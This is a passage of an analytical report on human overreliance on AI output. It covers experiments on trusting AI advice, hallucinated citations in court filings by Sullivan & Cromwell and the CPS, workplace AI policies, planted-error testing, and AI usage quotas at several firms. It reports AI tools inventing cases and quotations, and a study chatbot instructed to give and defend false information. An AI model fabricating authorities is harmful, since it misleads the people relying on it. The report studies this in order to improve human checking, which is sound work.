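The last group had read mammograms for an average of almost 11 years, but it contained only five people, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 45.5% figure is therefore based on 60 readings. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, so an employer who looked only at those cases would not have seen the value of experience.

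The radiologists' trust was partly reasonable, because a system that was wrong 30% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 images, would have only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. The opening images were misleading evidence, and a real system with that error rate would probably have made an error sooner. The ratings also had no consequences for patients, so the experiment does not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

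Other studies report smaller differences. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that when an AI labelled tutoring decisions wrongly, experienced tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and lay people 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the label came with written reasoning. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback on X-rays cut accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.8 points among participants as a whole.

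These studies compare people with different amounts of practice, who may also differ in other ways. Experience probably helps because an expert often has an answer in mind before seeing the AI's. A senior clerk who has handled a hundred flooded basements would probably ask about the drain. Months of experience with the assistant itself may have the opposite effect if the user mostly sees it give correct answers.

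### Knowing where the system fails

People could use their limited time better if they knew which answers to distrust. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to classify hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by what they showed, or birds by species. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some also saw a note whenever an item was of a type the AI did badly on. A note might say that the AI was right on only 20% of such items. Each person classified 30 items, ten of them of these error-prone types. The AI got three of those ten right, and 19 of the other 20.

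People who saw the notes beat people working alone by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. The difference on the satellite images, which people classified well unaided, was not significant. But the notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks.

Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that such descriptions help people catch errors, but the descriptions clearly helped with only one of the six error-prone types, a pair of similar woodpeckers. Much of the benefit came from people relying more on the AI when there was no note, which was sensible here because the AI was right on 95% of those items.

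The reviews show how hard it can be to use such knowledge. There were only two possible answers, so a person who followed the AI on every review without a note and chose the opposite on every review with one would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. Always following the AI would have scored 73%. People with the notes averaged less than that. They had been told when the AI was probably wrong, but apparently did not trust the figures enough to overrule it without a reason of their own.

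Cabrera and colleagues put the notes on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. A course asks more of people, because they have to learn the patterns and then recognise them at work. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined why an earlier attempt to teach such patterns had not improved people's answers when they worked with a language model. They propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

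Coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

Error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 200 are wrong. Of these answers, 1,000 concern exclusions, and 60 of those are wrong. The pattern "questions about exclusions" has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of about 0.06. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three, but they accept that a much lower ratio may justify a warning when mistakes are serious.

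If a check still finds 80% of errors, a clerk who learned this pattern and checked all 1,000 answers would find 48 of the 200 errors. Each check would be worth £240 to the insurer but only £4.80 to the clerk. As with a red light, he would therefore check only if the clause was already on the screen.

In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people the patterns in a model's failures helped them predict when it would fail. The combined accuracy of people and model had not shown a similar improvement. These results are compatible because someone may recognise that a model is bad at a kind of algebra and still be unable to solve the equation. A course for clerks should therefore teach them to read exclusions as well as to distrust the assistant's account of those exclusions.

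### Practice with feedback

People often learn a skill by practising it and seeing how well they did, but few experiments on AI advice give them that feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only ten included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case. None of the 74 randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without it.

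Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI explained its answers and people got no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Feedback may teach people which explanations to believe, but the studies differed in many other respects that could also account for the results.

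A clerk gets little such feedback from his ordinary work, but an insurer could give him practice letters in which some of the assistant's answers contain planted errors, and show him the correct clause after each letter. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice for clinicians, but it is a review and does not test them. The practice would also need a realistic share of correct answers near the end, because a clerk who has just seen the assistant fail on half of his practice letters may reject too many good answers in his real work.

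People may learn less from practice when they don't clearly find out whether each answer was right. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Because every student heard the lecture, the study could not isolate its effect.

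Working with AI during practice can also improve people's own judgement. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that novices in cancer diagnosis who had AI input only while training were later more accurate without it, and had a better sense of when they were right, than novices who had trained without AI. This is evidence about skill in the task itself, which a person needs in order to catch the AI's mistakes.

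### How long training lasts

Studies in Berger's reanalysis typically lasted one session, with a median of 30 cases. Experiments that short cannot show whether a clerk who takes a course in January still checks exclusions in June, after months of checks that mostly found nothing.

Skill may fade as well as vigilance. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and others of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the AI did cause the fall, routine use can erode the skill that *Tool and Trainer?* found AI could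 build in a training session. An insurer could guard against this by having clerks answer a few coverage questions each month without the assistant.

Knowledge of where a system fails can go out of date when the model changes. Stringham and colleagues compared two language models on the same 4,900 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five types of problem, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had a ratio that high on only one type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. People who had learned GPT-3.5's five weak types would have been too suspicious of GPT-4o on at least four of them. They would also have had no guidance on most of GPT-4o's errors, which fell outside the one type that met the cut-off.

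The errors that remain in better models are more scattered, so a course may have less to teach about the models' particular weaknesses. A new model can also bring new weaknesses. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described fixing one problem only for the model to start failing in unrelated ways. They suggest issuing updated descriptions with each new model so that users don't carry over the wrong expectations.

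An insurer that retests its assistant after changing the model should therefore also update the notes on its clerks' screens. The training course can still cover how to read a policy, because the exclusion for water from drains, which a model may miss, is the same whichever model the insurer uses.

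## Written rules on the use of AI

The cheapest way for an insurer to get AI answers checked is to order staff to check them. A sentence in the staff handbook, such as "verify everything the AI assistant writes", costs almost nothing and applies to every clerk at once. But the rule can affect a clerk's letter only if it covers the tool he is using and he knows about the rule, understands it, has time to follow it, and follows it when nobody is looking. If each of these five conditions held for 90% of answers, independently of the others, clerks would properly check only 59% of them.

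### A law firm with several safeguards

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the US, had extensive rules on the use of AI. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a non-existent case, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). In a letter to the judge on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the errors included AI hallucinations and described the safeguards that should have prevented them.

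| Safeguard | What the firm required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lawyers had to complete two modules before getting access to AI tools, and the firm tracked completion | The firm did not say whether the people who prepared the motion had completed them |
| Verification rule | Lawyers had to check every answer and citation from an AI tool independently | Those who prepared the motion did not follow it |
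| Citation review | The firm had a general review process for legal citations | The review missed the false citations and other errors |
| Oversight | Nothing could go to a court without professional judgement and oversight | The firm did not say who approved the motion or what they read |

The training made the verification rule clear by telling lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and it covered the consequences of AI errors in earlier cases. Because access depended on the training, anyone who used the firm's AI tools on the motion should have completed both modules. If a trained lawyer skipped the check, training and a clear rule were not enough to ensure verification. If someone used an outside chatbot, the firm's access controls did not cover the tool that caused the problem. The firm named neither the tool nor the people, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

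A schedule attached to the letter lists 42 passages to correct, but only 21 of them are in the motion. The rest are in other documents from the same case, and the firm said none of those errors came from AI. Many were trivial, such as a wrong paragraph number. Still, if the citation review also covered those documents, it was missing ordinary mistakes too, and more training about hallucinations would do little to fix that.

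Some of the errors in the motion were impossible to spot without opening the source. One correction changes the volume, pages and year of a real court decision. Another replaces a quotation with a different passage from the same case that makes much the same legal point. A reviewer who knew the law well could have missed both errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) suggests that lawyers also edit more lightly when they start from a finished AI draft. That is plausible, but according to the article, nobody outside the firm knows how much of its drafting AI does.

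The firm also did not say which errors in the motion came from AI, how much time the reviewers had, or whether they knew that AI had been used in the draft. Legal Cheek notes that it has not disclosed any disciplinary action. The letter concerns a single failure, so it does not show how many false citations the same safeguards had stopped before.

A rival law firm found the errors within about a week because it had good reason to look up the citations. Nobody had a similar reason to check the clerk's letter about the flooded basement.

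### Knowing the rule and what it means

Many employees have no rule on AI to follow, or don't know of one. The largest survey on the subject, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's summary, *Global Study*. In the original report, 56% of employees said they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. The answers date from 2024, and more workplaces probably have a policy by now, though staff may not have read it.

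Staff who have read the rule may still disagree about what "verify" means. The insurance clerk could confirm that the storm section exists and covers storm damage, not look at the exclusions, and honestly say he had verified the answer.

Lawyers face the same ambiguity. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the legal documents company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 AI-related errors in court filings. In 53% of the errors, the cited case did not exist. Another 26% misrepresented a real case, and 20% attributed false quotations to one. A lawyer who took "verify" to mean checking that each case exists would miss nearly half of these errors.

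In a trademark dispute in New York, a defence lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Misunderstanding explains at most a small part of this, because he kept filing false citations after the court warned him, and the judge found that he acted in bad faith. But a more conscientious person might also think that three rounds of AI review count as verification if the rule on verification doesn't name a source to check against.

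An insurer could avoid most of this confusion with a narrower rule, such as "Before you tell a customer that a loss is covered, read the exclusions in that customer's policy." The clerk would then know which letters to check, which document to open and what to look for.

### Fitting the rule into the working day

A clerk also has time to follow the narrower rule. On the earlier figures, a proper check takes 20 minutes, so a clerk with 30 letters to finish in a day would need ten hours to check them all, in addition to the time spent writing them. If one letter in ten concerns an exclusion, checking only those would take an hour.

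A clerk who can't check every letter has to choose which ones to check, and a rule to "verify everything" doesn't help him choose. He will probably check the ones that look odd, as he would have without the rule. His manager also learns little from finding an unchecked letter, because every clerk leaves some unchecked.

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI, including relying on it without evaluating its output. The correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.31), with differences in strain accounting for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use. This is what one would expect if checking is among the first tasks people drop on a busy day, but it doesn't show that strain causes them to skip checks. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency filing, so haste may have contributed there too, although the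 firm did not say so.

### What people do when nobody is looking

In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. 24% said they did so rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The 66% counts everyone who had ever done this, not the share of answers that went unchecked. It also doesn't measure rule-breaking, because many of these employees had no rule telling them to check, and some of the answers may not have been worth checking. On average, about half of employees said they regularly engage critically with AI, for example by verifying its output.

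In an anonymous survey, almost half of employees who use AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies. About half said they had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. Even with anonymity, people may have understated such behaviour because it reflects badly on them.

Employees were more likely to report these breaches if their organisation had a rule against them.

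| Organisation's position on generative AI | Employees reporting such breaches |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
| Has a policy on its use | 56% |
| Employee unsure whether there is a policy | 38% |
| Has no policy | 33% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG report concludes that outright bans may be ineffective, but the table is weak evidence for that. Any use of generative AI breaches a ban, while employees without a policy have fewer rules to break. Organisations with more sensitive data, or more staff already misusing AI, may also be more likely to impose a ban. Most importantly, the figures cover only employees who use AI. If a ban persuaded eight clerks out of ten to stay away from chatbots, the figures would include only the other two, and the ban would look like a failure. The survey does show that some people keep using AI despite a ban, and an insurer that relies on one can expect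 some of its clerks to use AI in secret.

### Tools the organisation did not supply

Some people break a rule on AI without realising they have used AI. In 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, cited a Court of Appeal ruling that did not exist. It probably came from an AI-generated summary in an internet search, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*. The CPS had a strict policy that a person must review AI output. But people can only follow such a policy if they recognise AI output, and a web search may return an AI summary they didn't ask for.

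AI text is even harder to recognise once a colleague has copied it into another document. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that, in an earlier extradition case, two non-existent authorities appeared in one CPS document and then in a second. Anyone who took them from the first document would have had no particular reason to suspect AI. The CPS reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer, found no concerns and judged the risk of a repeat to be low, but that review could not have shown whether others were making similar mistakes.

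After the later case, the CPS reminded staff to cite case law only from reliable legal sources. This rule works better for this purpose than one about AI, because a prosecutor can follow it without knowing where a citation first came from. The insurer's rule about reading the customer's policy likewise applies whether the clerk's answer came from the company's assistant, a chatbot on his phone or a colleague.

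Rules for staff can also miss work that an organisation buys from others. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) mentions a Canadian lawyer who had banned AI tools at his firm but then filed an outside contractor's draft that contained AI hallucinations. The court held the lawyer responsible. An insurer that sends overflow letters to an outside firm would need to put its checking rule in the contract, and would still know less about how that firm works than about its own claims department.

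### What the number of court cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It contained 99 cases in May 2025, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025). Charlotin's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

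These totals exaggerate how fast the problem grew at first, because Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025 and had to find the earlier ones. The quarterly figures for 2026 are more useful. They fell from 462 to 435 to 376, though some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases from the summer. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but judging by the quarterly figures, only about 700 of them date from that period, assuming the second-quarter cases came at an even pace. The rest were probably older cases that he found later.

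The database shows that false citations still reach courts years after the first widely reported case. In that case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. But the count doesn't measure how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with it. If the number of such filings doubled and the count stayed the same, the rate would halve. Use seems to be rising. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks (2026) cites in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

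The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik. The count can therefore fall because lawyers make fewer mistakes, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, or because judges stop mentioning them in their decisions. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. LawDistrict put the share at 60% for US cases. These cases provide no evidence about employers' rules. If the same share held for the whole database, about 930 of the 2,334 cases would involve lawyers or other representatives. The database does not systematically record whether the lawyer's firm had a policy on AI, so it can't show whether firms with a policy do better than firms without one.

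The recent fall in false citations isn't good evidence that lawyers have started to follow the rules, either. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools. Researchers who retested 20 models for known weaknesses found that new ones almost never invent academic references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The number of false citations reaching court would therefore fall even if lawyers checked no more often than before. They might even check less, and so miss more of the errors that better models still make, such as citing a real case for something it didn't decide.

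### What large companies say about overreliance

Most companies don't publish their internal rules, so outsiders can usually see only the risks that companies discuss in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of any of 24 AI risks, including overreliance.

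Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate was 62%. Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Overreliance was one of the other 19 risks, which together accounted for the rest. Experts in a companion study considered finance and insurance one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks in general. But even in sectors the experts judged extremely vulnerable to a particular risk, companies usually didn't acknowledge it.

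If an annual report doesn't mention a risk, that is only weak evidence of how the company handles it. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without doing much about it. They counted a risk as acknowledged even if the company described no response to it. A bank with a strict rule on checking AI output could therefore never mention overreliance, while a bank that mentions it could have no such rule. This leaves customers and investors with little evidence of whether staff check what an AI system writes.

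### What rules can achieve

Rules work best when software can enforce them. Sullivan & Cromwell withheld access to its AI tools until its lawyers had finished the training. An insurer can block public chatbots on its computers and stop its AI assistant from opening files that a clerk should not read. These measures don't cover a clerk's own phone, but they make breaking the rules less convenient and less likely to happen by accident.

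A written rule also settles in advance what the organisation expects. Sullivan & Cromwell could tell the judge that anyone who failed to verify AI output had broken its policy. In the extradition case, the CPS said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer did not check the document properly. Without a rule, an employer and an employee could later disagree about whether anyone had asked for a check.

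A specific rule can protect the clerk as well. If he reads the exclusions in the customer's policy, as the rule requires, but misunderstands one, he can show that he did what the insurer asked. He can also point to the rule when a manager wants the letters out faster. A rule to "verify everything" protects him much less, because after almost any mistake the insurer can say that he should have verified more.

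Rules also give an employer grounds for discipline. Wilbur reports that two lawyers at the US firm Morgan & Morgan cited non-existent cases produced by AI, and that the firm then reminded its more than 1,000 lawyers that using fictitious cases in filings could get them fired. That threat may well make people more careful, but this depends on the employer finding out about breaches and on the rule being one that a careful person can follow. If full compliance takes ten hours of checking a day, the insurer could discipline any clerk it liked, and breaking the rule would not show that a clerk was careless.

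## Monitoring, incentives and penalties

An insurer that orders its clerks to read the exclusions will want to know whether they do. Its claims software can record which clauses clerks open, how long they spend on each letter, what they paste from the AI assistant, how often they override it, what they edit and when they sign off. The insurer could then reward careful clerks or penalise careless ones, but only if it can use these records to tell which are which.

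### What a log of someone's work shows

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in users' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, which a browser extension logged. Their 77 participants, recruited at two universities, used a chatbot to rank survival items, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it if anyone asked. They then grouped similar sequences of actions and compared them with how far the false information had affected each person's work.

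| Behaviour | Heavy overreliance | Light overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three pastes a minute, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting (article and trip) | No distinctive pattern | Read the task before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then finished the ranking alone |
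| Editing (article) | Scrolled broadly, then pasted a long passage at the end | Made small changes in specific places |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused for a long time, asked the chatbot, then adopted its answer | No distinctive pattern |

These are differences between groups and would be unreliable as a test of one person. No pattern appeared in all three tasks, and only seven people had the habit of going back to the chatbot for each item. Of the 54 groups of similar actions that passed the researchers' quality checks, 36 had no significant link with either heavy or light overreliance.

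Blanchard and colleagues think such traces may reveal more about checking than people's reports of satisfaction or confidence. That seems right, but a trace doesn't show what someone believed. A clerk who pastes a whole paragraph may have read the policy on paper first. A clerk who keeps the exclusions open for ten minutes may be on the phone instead of reading them. An edit may correct the assistant's account of the cover or only its spelling.

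### What a 2% override rate means

An override shows at least that a clerk disagreed with the assistant, so managers may treat overrides as the best evidence of judgement. Suppose the clerks in each of three departments override 200 of 10,000 answers, or 2%.

| Department | Wrong answers | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Share of errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good assistant, careful clerks | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
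| Good assistant, inattentive clerks | 200 | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| Poor assistant, overstretched clerks | 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 19% |

A low override rate, like a high approval rate, can mean that the advice is good or that hardly anyone is checking it. Liu and colleagues similarly criticise studies that look only at results, saying they cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

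*Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the investment firm AllianceBernstein asks its asset managers how often they overrode the AI, whether they recorded the decision, and whether they were right most of the time. The answers would reveal the inattentive clerks, because nearly all their overrides are mistakes. But they would not distinguish the department with the poor assistant from the one with careful clerks, because 95% of overrides are right in both.

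The departments differ in the answers that clerks accepted. In a random sample of 200 accepted answers, a specialist would probably find no errors in the careful department, about four in the inattentive one and about 17 in the one with the poor assistant. An insurer that tracks overrides should therefore review a sample of accepted answers too.

Spot checks become expensive when errors are rare. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, specialists would have to check about 10,000 answers to find 200 real errors and learn what happened to them. At £8 per answer, that would cost £80,000.

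### Planting known errors

The insurer can avoid most of that cost by planting errors in the work. Many of the experiments described earlier did this, including Skitka's flight task with its false directives, because the researchers then know which answers are wrong. It is the most direct test of whether people catch errors, since it measures the result the insurer cares about instead of a habit that may not lead to it.

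Suppose the insurer slips 200 known errors into its clerks' ordinary work over several months, and they catch 60. The detection rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

30% ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) = 30% ± 6.4 percentage points

so the true rate is probably between about 24% and 36%. That is precise enough to tell the insurer that its clerks miss most errors, but it says little about any one of them. If ten clerks each received 20 planted errors, the true rate of a clerk who caught six could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. An insurer that disciplined its lowest scorers after one round would partly be punishing bad luck.

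Together, the test results and the software's records show why clerks miss errors. If clerks opened the policy for 80 of the 200 planted errors and caught 60 of those, the main problem is that they don't look. If they opened it for all 200 and still caught only 60, they need help reading exclusions. The insurer should also count how many correct answers the same clerks reject. Before any letters reach customers, its software has to intercept the 140 with planted errors that the clerks missed.

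Airports have used such a test for years. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a fictional gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the security officer spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Officers whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Many countries require airports to use the system (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

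Officers know that some bags contain planted targets but not which ones, and this knowledge may change how they search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* considers two ways planted targets could help people find rare real ones. The feedback may teach them, or the extra targets may make them expect to find something. If the benefit comes mostly from expectation, it could fade soon after the planted targets stop appearing.

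The same knowledge would give the insurance clerk more reason to check. Adding 200 planted errors to 10,000 real answers, of which 200 are already wrong, raises the share of wrong answers he sees from 2% to about 3.9%. If missing a planted error costs him the same £100 as missing a real one, the value of a check to him rises from £1.60 to £3.14. That is still less than the £8 cost of a 20-minute check. But if the clause were already on his screen and a check took seven minutes, or £2.80, the planted errors would make checking worthwhile when it otherwise would not be.

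Tests that staff can recognise are much less useful. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios, which could make the system less effective. An insurer could reduce this problem by reusing its own assistant's past mistakes. It should also run the tests throughout the year, since clerks who know that testing takes place in March will be most careful then, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

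### Paying people to be right

People reject more bad advice when they have something to gain from doing so. Shaw and Nave's Study 3 gave 450 participants the same kind of reasoning puzzles as their first two studies, with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. For each correct answer, 238 participants earned $0.20 and a chance in a $20 lottery, and they learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone also did one puzzle without the assistant.

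| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on the puzzle without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. On these puzzles, people followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just warier. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to 34.5.

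However, people with the bonus and feedback still followed wrong advice more than half the time. They also did worse with a wrong assistant (45.5%) than on the puzzle they did without one (64.2%). That gap of almost 19 points was larger than the gap of about 12 points among people who got neither. The bonus and feedback apparently made people work harder whether or not they had help, but wrong advice still led them to miss many answers they could have got right alone.

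Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately, so either could account for most of the improvement. Feedback would have shown anyone who followed the assistant that it was often wrong, giving them a good reason to stop trusting it. In the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, small payments and losses only slightly helped people who had AI. But people can solve a puzzle by reasoning, which won't tell them the colour of a team's uniform in a film, so the two results don't show that feedback matters more than money.

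Workplaces rarely give feedback within seconds of a decision. Planting errors in the AI output is one of the few ways to tell a clerk immediately that he has approved a wrong answer.

On the earlier figures, a bonus alone would have to be about £400 for each error caught to make checking every letter worthwhile for the clerk. The insurer could afford that, but the bonus would also give him a reason to word his questions badly so that the assistant makes more errors. The insurer could avoid this by paying only for planted errors, which it controls, or for a department's overall accuracy.

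### Holding people to account

Penalties increase the clerk's loss from an error, so in theory they should work like a bonus. Experiments suggest the effect depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. If an insurer instead holds its clerks accountable for how many letters they finish, they have a reason to check less.

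A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

Professionals may respond differently. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making some airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps an experimenter's instruction adds little for people who are already responsible for passengers' lives. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the instruction, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, though, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say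 they feel accountable.

These experiments reveal little about how people protect themselves from blame at work. A clerk who fears a reprimand can refer every letter to a coverage specialist at no expense to himself, and the specialist then takes the blame for any mistake. At £20 each, referrals may be worth paying for on letters that could each cost the insurer £5,000. But referring all 10,000 routine letters, where a mistake costs £50, would cost £200,000 and prevent at most £10,000 worth of errors. Penalising clerks for passing on wrong answers but not for rejecting right ones encourages them to refer letters even when this costs more than the errors it would prevent.

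The clerk can also hide his use of AI. According to The Irish Times, many office workers worried after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 that their employers would see using it as cheating, and were more likely to hide it than boast about it. If an insurer punishes mistakes made with AI more harshly than other mistakes, a clerk can copy a wrong answer from a chatbot on his phone and present the mistake as his own. Reported AI errors would fall, and the insurer would know less about where its clerks need help.

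The threat of punishment also doesn't deter everyone, since courts have kept receiving false citations years after judges began fining lawyers for them. An insurer would probably do better to penalise a clerk for skipping a specific check he had time to do than for every error he lets through. The clerk would then have less reason to hide an honest mistake.

### Quotas for using AI

Some employers punish staff for using AI too little, as others do for using it carelessly. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. In the first month, only 14.8% of the roughly 5,000 eligible employees tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It gave a formal warning for the first failure and fined repeat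 offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The quota got people to try the assistant. In April 2025, its first month, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged toward the end of the month, and 31% of them were either exact repeats or unrelated to work.

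In July the company's headquarters halved the quota without looking at what employees were asking. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a guideline, so branches adopted it at different times, and 15 kept the old quota until at least December. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower quota reduced queries by about 29 per employee per month, or 30% of the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The number of other queries did not change significantly. Among more than 500 sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%.

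The branches were not chosen at random, so better-run ones may have switched sooner, although sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Sales could have risen because people stopped spending time on pointless queries. The study measures what people asked but not whether they checked the answers, so it can't show whether the quota led to more overreliance.

A usage quota can easily conflict with a rule to check every answer. If an insurer required a clerk to make 200 queries a month and each answer took 20 minutes to check, he would spend about 67 hours a month on checks, or more than 40% of a 160-hour month. He could meet both requirements only by asking questions whose answers don't matter, so he would meet the quota without using the assistant for his work.

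Similar targets have spread among large companies. Accenture tracks senior staff's weekly log-ins to its AI tools and considers them when deciding on promotions, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage*. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by how much they used it. Some employees automated unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings. Amazon said the figures played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them.

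Amazon later took the rankings offline, and a senior executive asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it. One engineer quoted by The Irish Times said the push for AI at his own workplace had led to mistakes that took a long time to repair. The law firm Shoosmiths offered a £1 million bonus if its staff entered a million prompts in a year, and they reached the target four months early. Its next bonus depends on training accreditations instead.

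### Measures that become targets

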